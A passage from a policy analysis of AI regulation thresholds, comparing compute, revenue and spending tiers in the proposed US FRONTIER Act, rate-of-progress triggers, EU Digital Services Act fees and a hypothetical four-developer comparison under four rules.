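He would be right about a bill that used only a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million in 2024, and falling hardware prices would have roughly halved that by now. Many start-ups can raise $3.5 million. But a start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, earned $40 million from AI and spent $100 million on research would have no obligations under the June framework, because it would fall below both the revenue and research-spending thresholds. The objection applies to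 companies like that only if the draft bill dropped or weakened those two tests. The public cannot yet check whether it did, because Baker Botts attribute the tests to the framework and describe the bill as an early, private draft.

Sacks also wrote "eventually", and fixed revenue thresholds become outdated too. A company that earned $60 million from AI and doubled that every year would pass $500 million in a little over three years, but few people would still call it a start-up by then. The complaint is more defensible when applied to established software companies, which a low compute threshold is more likely to cover. One of them could earn $500 million from AI features in its existing products and train a single model above 10^25 FLOP without coming near the frontier. Congress could address this by letting a regulator raise the revenue threshold as the industry grows, or by counting only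 revenue from models that a company trained itself.

Moving the compute line to 10^26 would also spare such firms, but it would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic is in effect asking for a law that would cover more of its own models than the state laws do. It also has a commercial interest, because it already does much of what the draft requires, and rivals that do not would face new costs. The money tests limit those costs to rivals that can afford them.

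### Tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, compute determines which developers are covered, and money determines how much each must do. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties of each tier, and developers must also meet those of any lower tiers.

| Tier | Test, besides training above 10^26 operations | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency report when it releases a model; reports of critical safety incidents |
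| Large | Over the past 36 months, more than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI development spending | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration, reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

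*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier holds roughly five companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) calls the scheme "risk-based", although the tiers depend on a developer's size. A particular model's risk matters mainly later, when the verifier assesses it or the Commerce Secretary considers an emergency order to restrict the model.

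The revenue test for large developers is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, compared with California's $500 million. In practice, the spending test mostly determines which developers count as large. It counts money spent on training, security and evaluation regardless of how the company classifies it, which makes the test harder to avoid by moving costs between accounts.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, applied a revenue test even to the basic category, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale could therefore have trained very large models without having any duties under the act. The July bill closed only part of this gap, although *Congress moves at tech pace* credits it with closing the gap entirely. The transparency report is due when a developer releases a model, and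 the two higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that spent $3 billion without selling or releasing anything would therefore have to file incident reports but do little else. The same laboratory would have all the duties under Anthropic's framework, where either revenue or research spending is enough.

The incident reports would still be useful because a developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. California's law does not cover most such cases.

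Congress may never vote on these figures. Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November but had not published the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. They add that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Neither account mentions new compute or spending figures, but this is only weak evidence that the July figures have survived, because a bill's numbers can change until it is published.

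### Triggers on the rate of progress

No measure of size, whether in operations or dollars, would capture a sudden gain from a better algorithm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trigger that would. The paper calls for the leading companies to share minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, and it bases the threshold for AI systems that automate AI research on the speed of progress. The procedure is to measure AI progress, establish the normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks it.

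Suppose the best models gain 12 points a year on a capability index. A model released three months after the previous leader should then score about 3 points higher. If it scores 9 points higher, progress has run at three times the normal rate, and extra duties begin regardless of how much compute produced the jump.

The choice of baseline could make such a rule ineffective. If progress sped up by a fifth every year and the regulator recalculated the trend every year, no model would ever appear far above the trend, even though the rate of progress would double in four years. A baseline fixed in 2026 would avoid this, but it might soon put every new model over the limit. The rule also triggers late, because developers have to train and test a model before its score can break the trend.

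For misuse, Anterola and colleagues combine capability with exposure. They estimate the harm from attacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success, and the damage, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They multiply the result by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for published parameters.

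In an example with invented figures, a model that added $800 million of harm a year through public access would stay under a limit of $1 billion. Publishing its parameters would multiply the harm by 2, to $1.6 billion, while restricting it to vetted customers would multiply the harm by 0.2, to $160 million. The limit stays fixed, but the harm counted against it grows with exposure, and the developer can lower it by being careful. The inputs are hard to establish. The values in their cyberattack model are illustrative assumptions, and they found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons.

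Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested limiting the pace of AI development directly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes his outline of 30 November, which includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. If each generation needed the previous one's help, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. The law would still need some kind of threshold to define which models were powerful enough to require a wait.

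### A fee that grows above a line

The EU's Digital Services Act already combines a threshold with a fee that grows with the number of users. An online platform or search engine can come under the Act's heaviest duties once it has 45 million average monthly users in the EU. That is a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by 5 percent or more. Services above the threshold also pay the Commission the yearly fee for their supervision, which is capped at 0.05 percent of the company's worldwide net income.

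If supervision costs €50 million and three platforms have 50, 150 and 300 million users, their fees are €5 million, €15 million and €30 million. A platform with 44 million users pays nothing, so the fee has a notch. Charging only for users beyond the first 45 million would remove the notch, and the three platforms would then pay about €0.7 million, €14.4 million and €34.9 million.

The income cap causes a different problem, because a company that makes no profit pays no fee however many users it has. If the largest platform in the example made a loss, the other two would have to pay €12.5 million and €37.5 million, up to their own caps, to cover the full cost. Meta has complained about this. An AI version of the fee should probably cap payments by revenue instead, since a fast-growing developer may spend everything it earns on chips.

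Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in those decisions rather than in a delegated act, as the Act required. The court did not reject basing fees on user numbers, and it left the fees in force for a limited time so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

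The count itself has also led to litigation. The fashion retailer Zalando argued that only about 30 million of its users counted, because the rest had not seen offers from outside sellers. The same court used the full figure of 83 million because Zalando could not show which users had seen such offers. A fee based on inference compute would bring similar disputes, for instance over whether an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation, so the legislature should settle the counting method before anyone is charged. New York and Illinois still have to do this for the pro rata shares they will collect from large developers.

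### Four developers under four rules

The table shows how four rules would apply to four hypothetical developers. A chat service trains a small model, serves it to a very large number of users and earns $1.5 billion a year. A private laboratory spends $2 billion a year on research, sells nothing and uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year to run its own research agents. A start-up earns $40 million and spends $100 million on research. A market leader earns $20 billion, spends $12 billion on research and trains its largest model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

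Every developer above the plain 10^25 line has full duties, meaning notification, incident reports, a safety framework and a yearly audit. The 10^26 line works like California's, with the heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue. The charge is $125,000 per 10^25 FLOP of inference, including internal use. The combined rule has three parts:

- Anybody who trains above 10^25 FLOP notifies the state and reports incidents.
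- Such a developer also needs a safety framework and a yearly audit if it earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research.
- Anybody who performs more than 10^26 FLOP of inference in a year reports the total and pays the same charge, but only on the excess.

| Developer | 10^25 line | 10^26 line with revenue test | Charge on inference | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
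| Chat service: trains at 6 × 10^24, serves 10^27 a year | Nothing | Nothing | $12.5m | Usage report and $11.3m |
| Private laboratory: trains at 2 × 10^26, releases nothing | Full duties | Incident reports | $2.5m | Full duties, usage report and $1.3m |
| Start-up: trains at 2 × 10^25, serves 10^25 a year | Full duties | Nothing | $0.1m | Notification and incident reports |
| Market leader: trains at 3 × 10^26, serves 10^28 a year | Full duties | Full duties | $125m | Full duties, usage report and $124m |

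The plain 10^25 line imposes the same paperwork on the start-up as on the market leader. The 10^26 line spares the start-up but requires almost nothing of the private laboratory. A charge on inference applies to all four, but $2.5 million is only about 0.1% of a laboratory's $2 billion budget, and paying it would reveal nothing about what the laboratory had built.

The combined rule subjects the private laboratory to an audit and places a light duty on the start-up. It works less well for the chat service, which reports a figure and makes a payment, but nobody examines its model. If that model defrauds people or harms children, the state will need rules aimed at those harms, or a power like the European Commission's to designate a model that falls below the threshold. The combined rule also costs more to run, because the state has to check training totals, inference totals, revenue and research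 spending, and companies can dispute each one.

The charge would raise about $136 million from these four developers, nine-tenths of it from the market leader. A state that only wanted to pay for supervision could start from its budget, as the EU does, and work out the rate. To raise $10 million a year, the rate would be about $9,200 per 10^25 FLOP, and the market leader would pay $9.1 million.

Both thresholds in the combined rule would become outdated, but an outdated payment threshold would do less harm because the fee starts from zero there. If growth in inference put a small company 10% above 10^26 FLOP, it would owe $125,000 at the original rate and have to file a one-page report. An outdated training threshold could leave a dangerous model unexamined, so the state would need to review that threshold most often.
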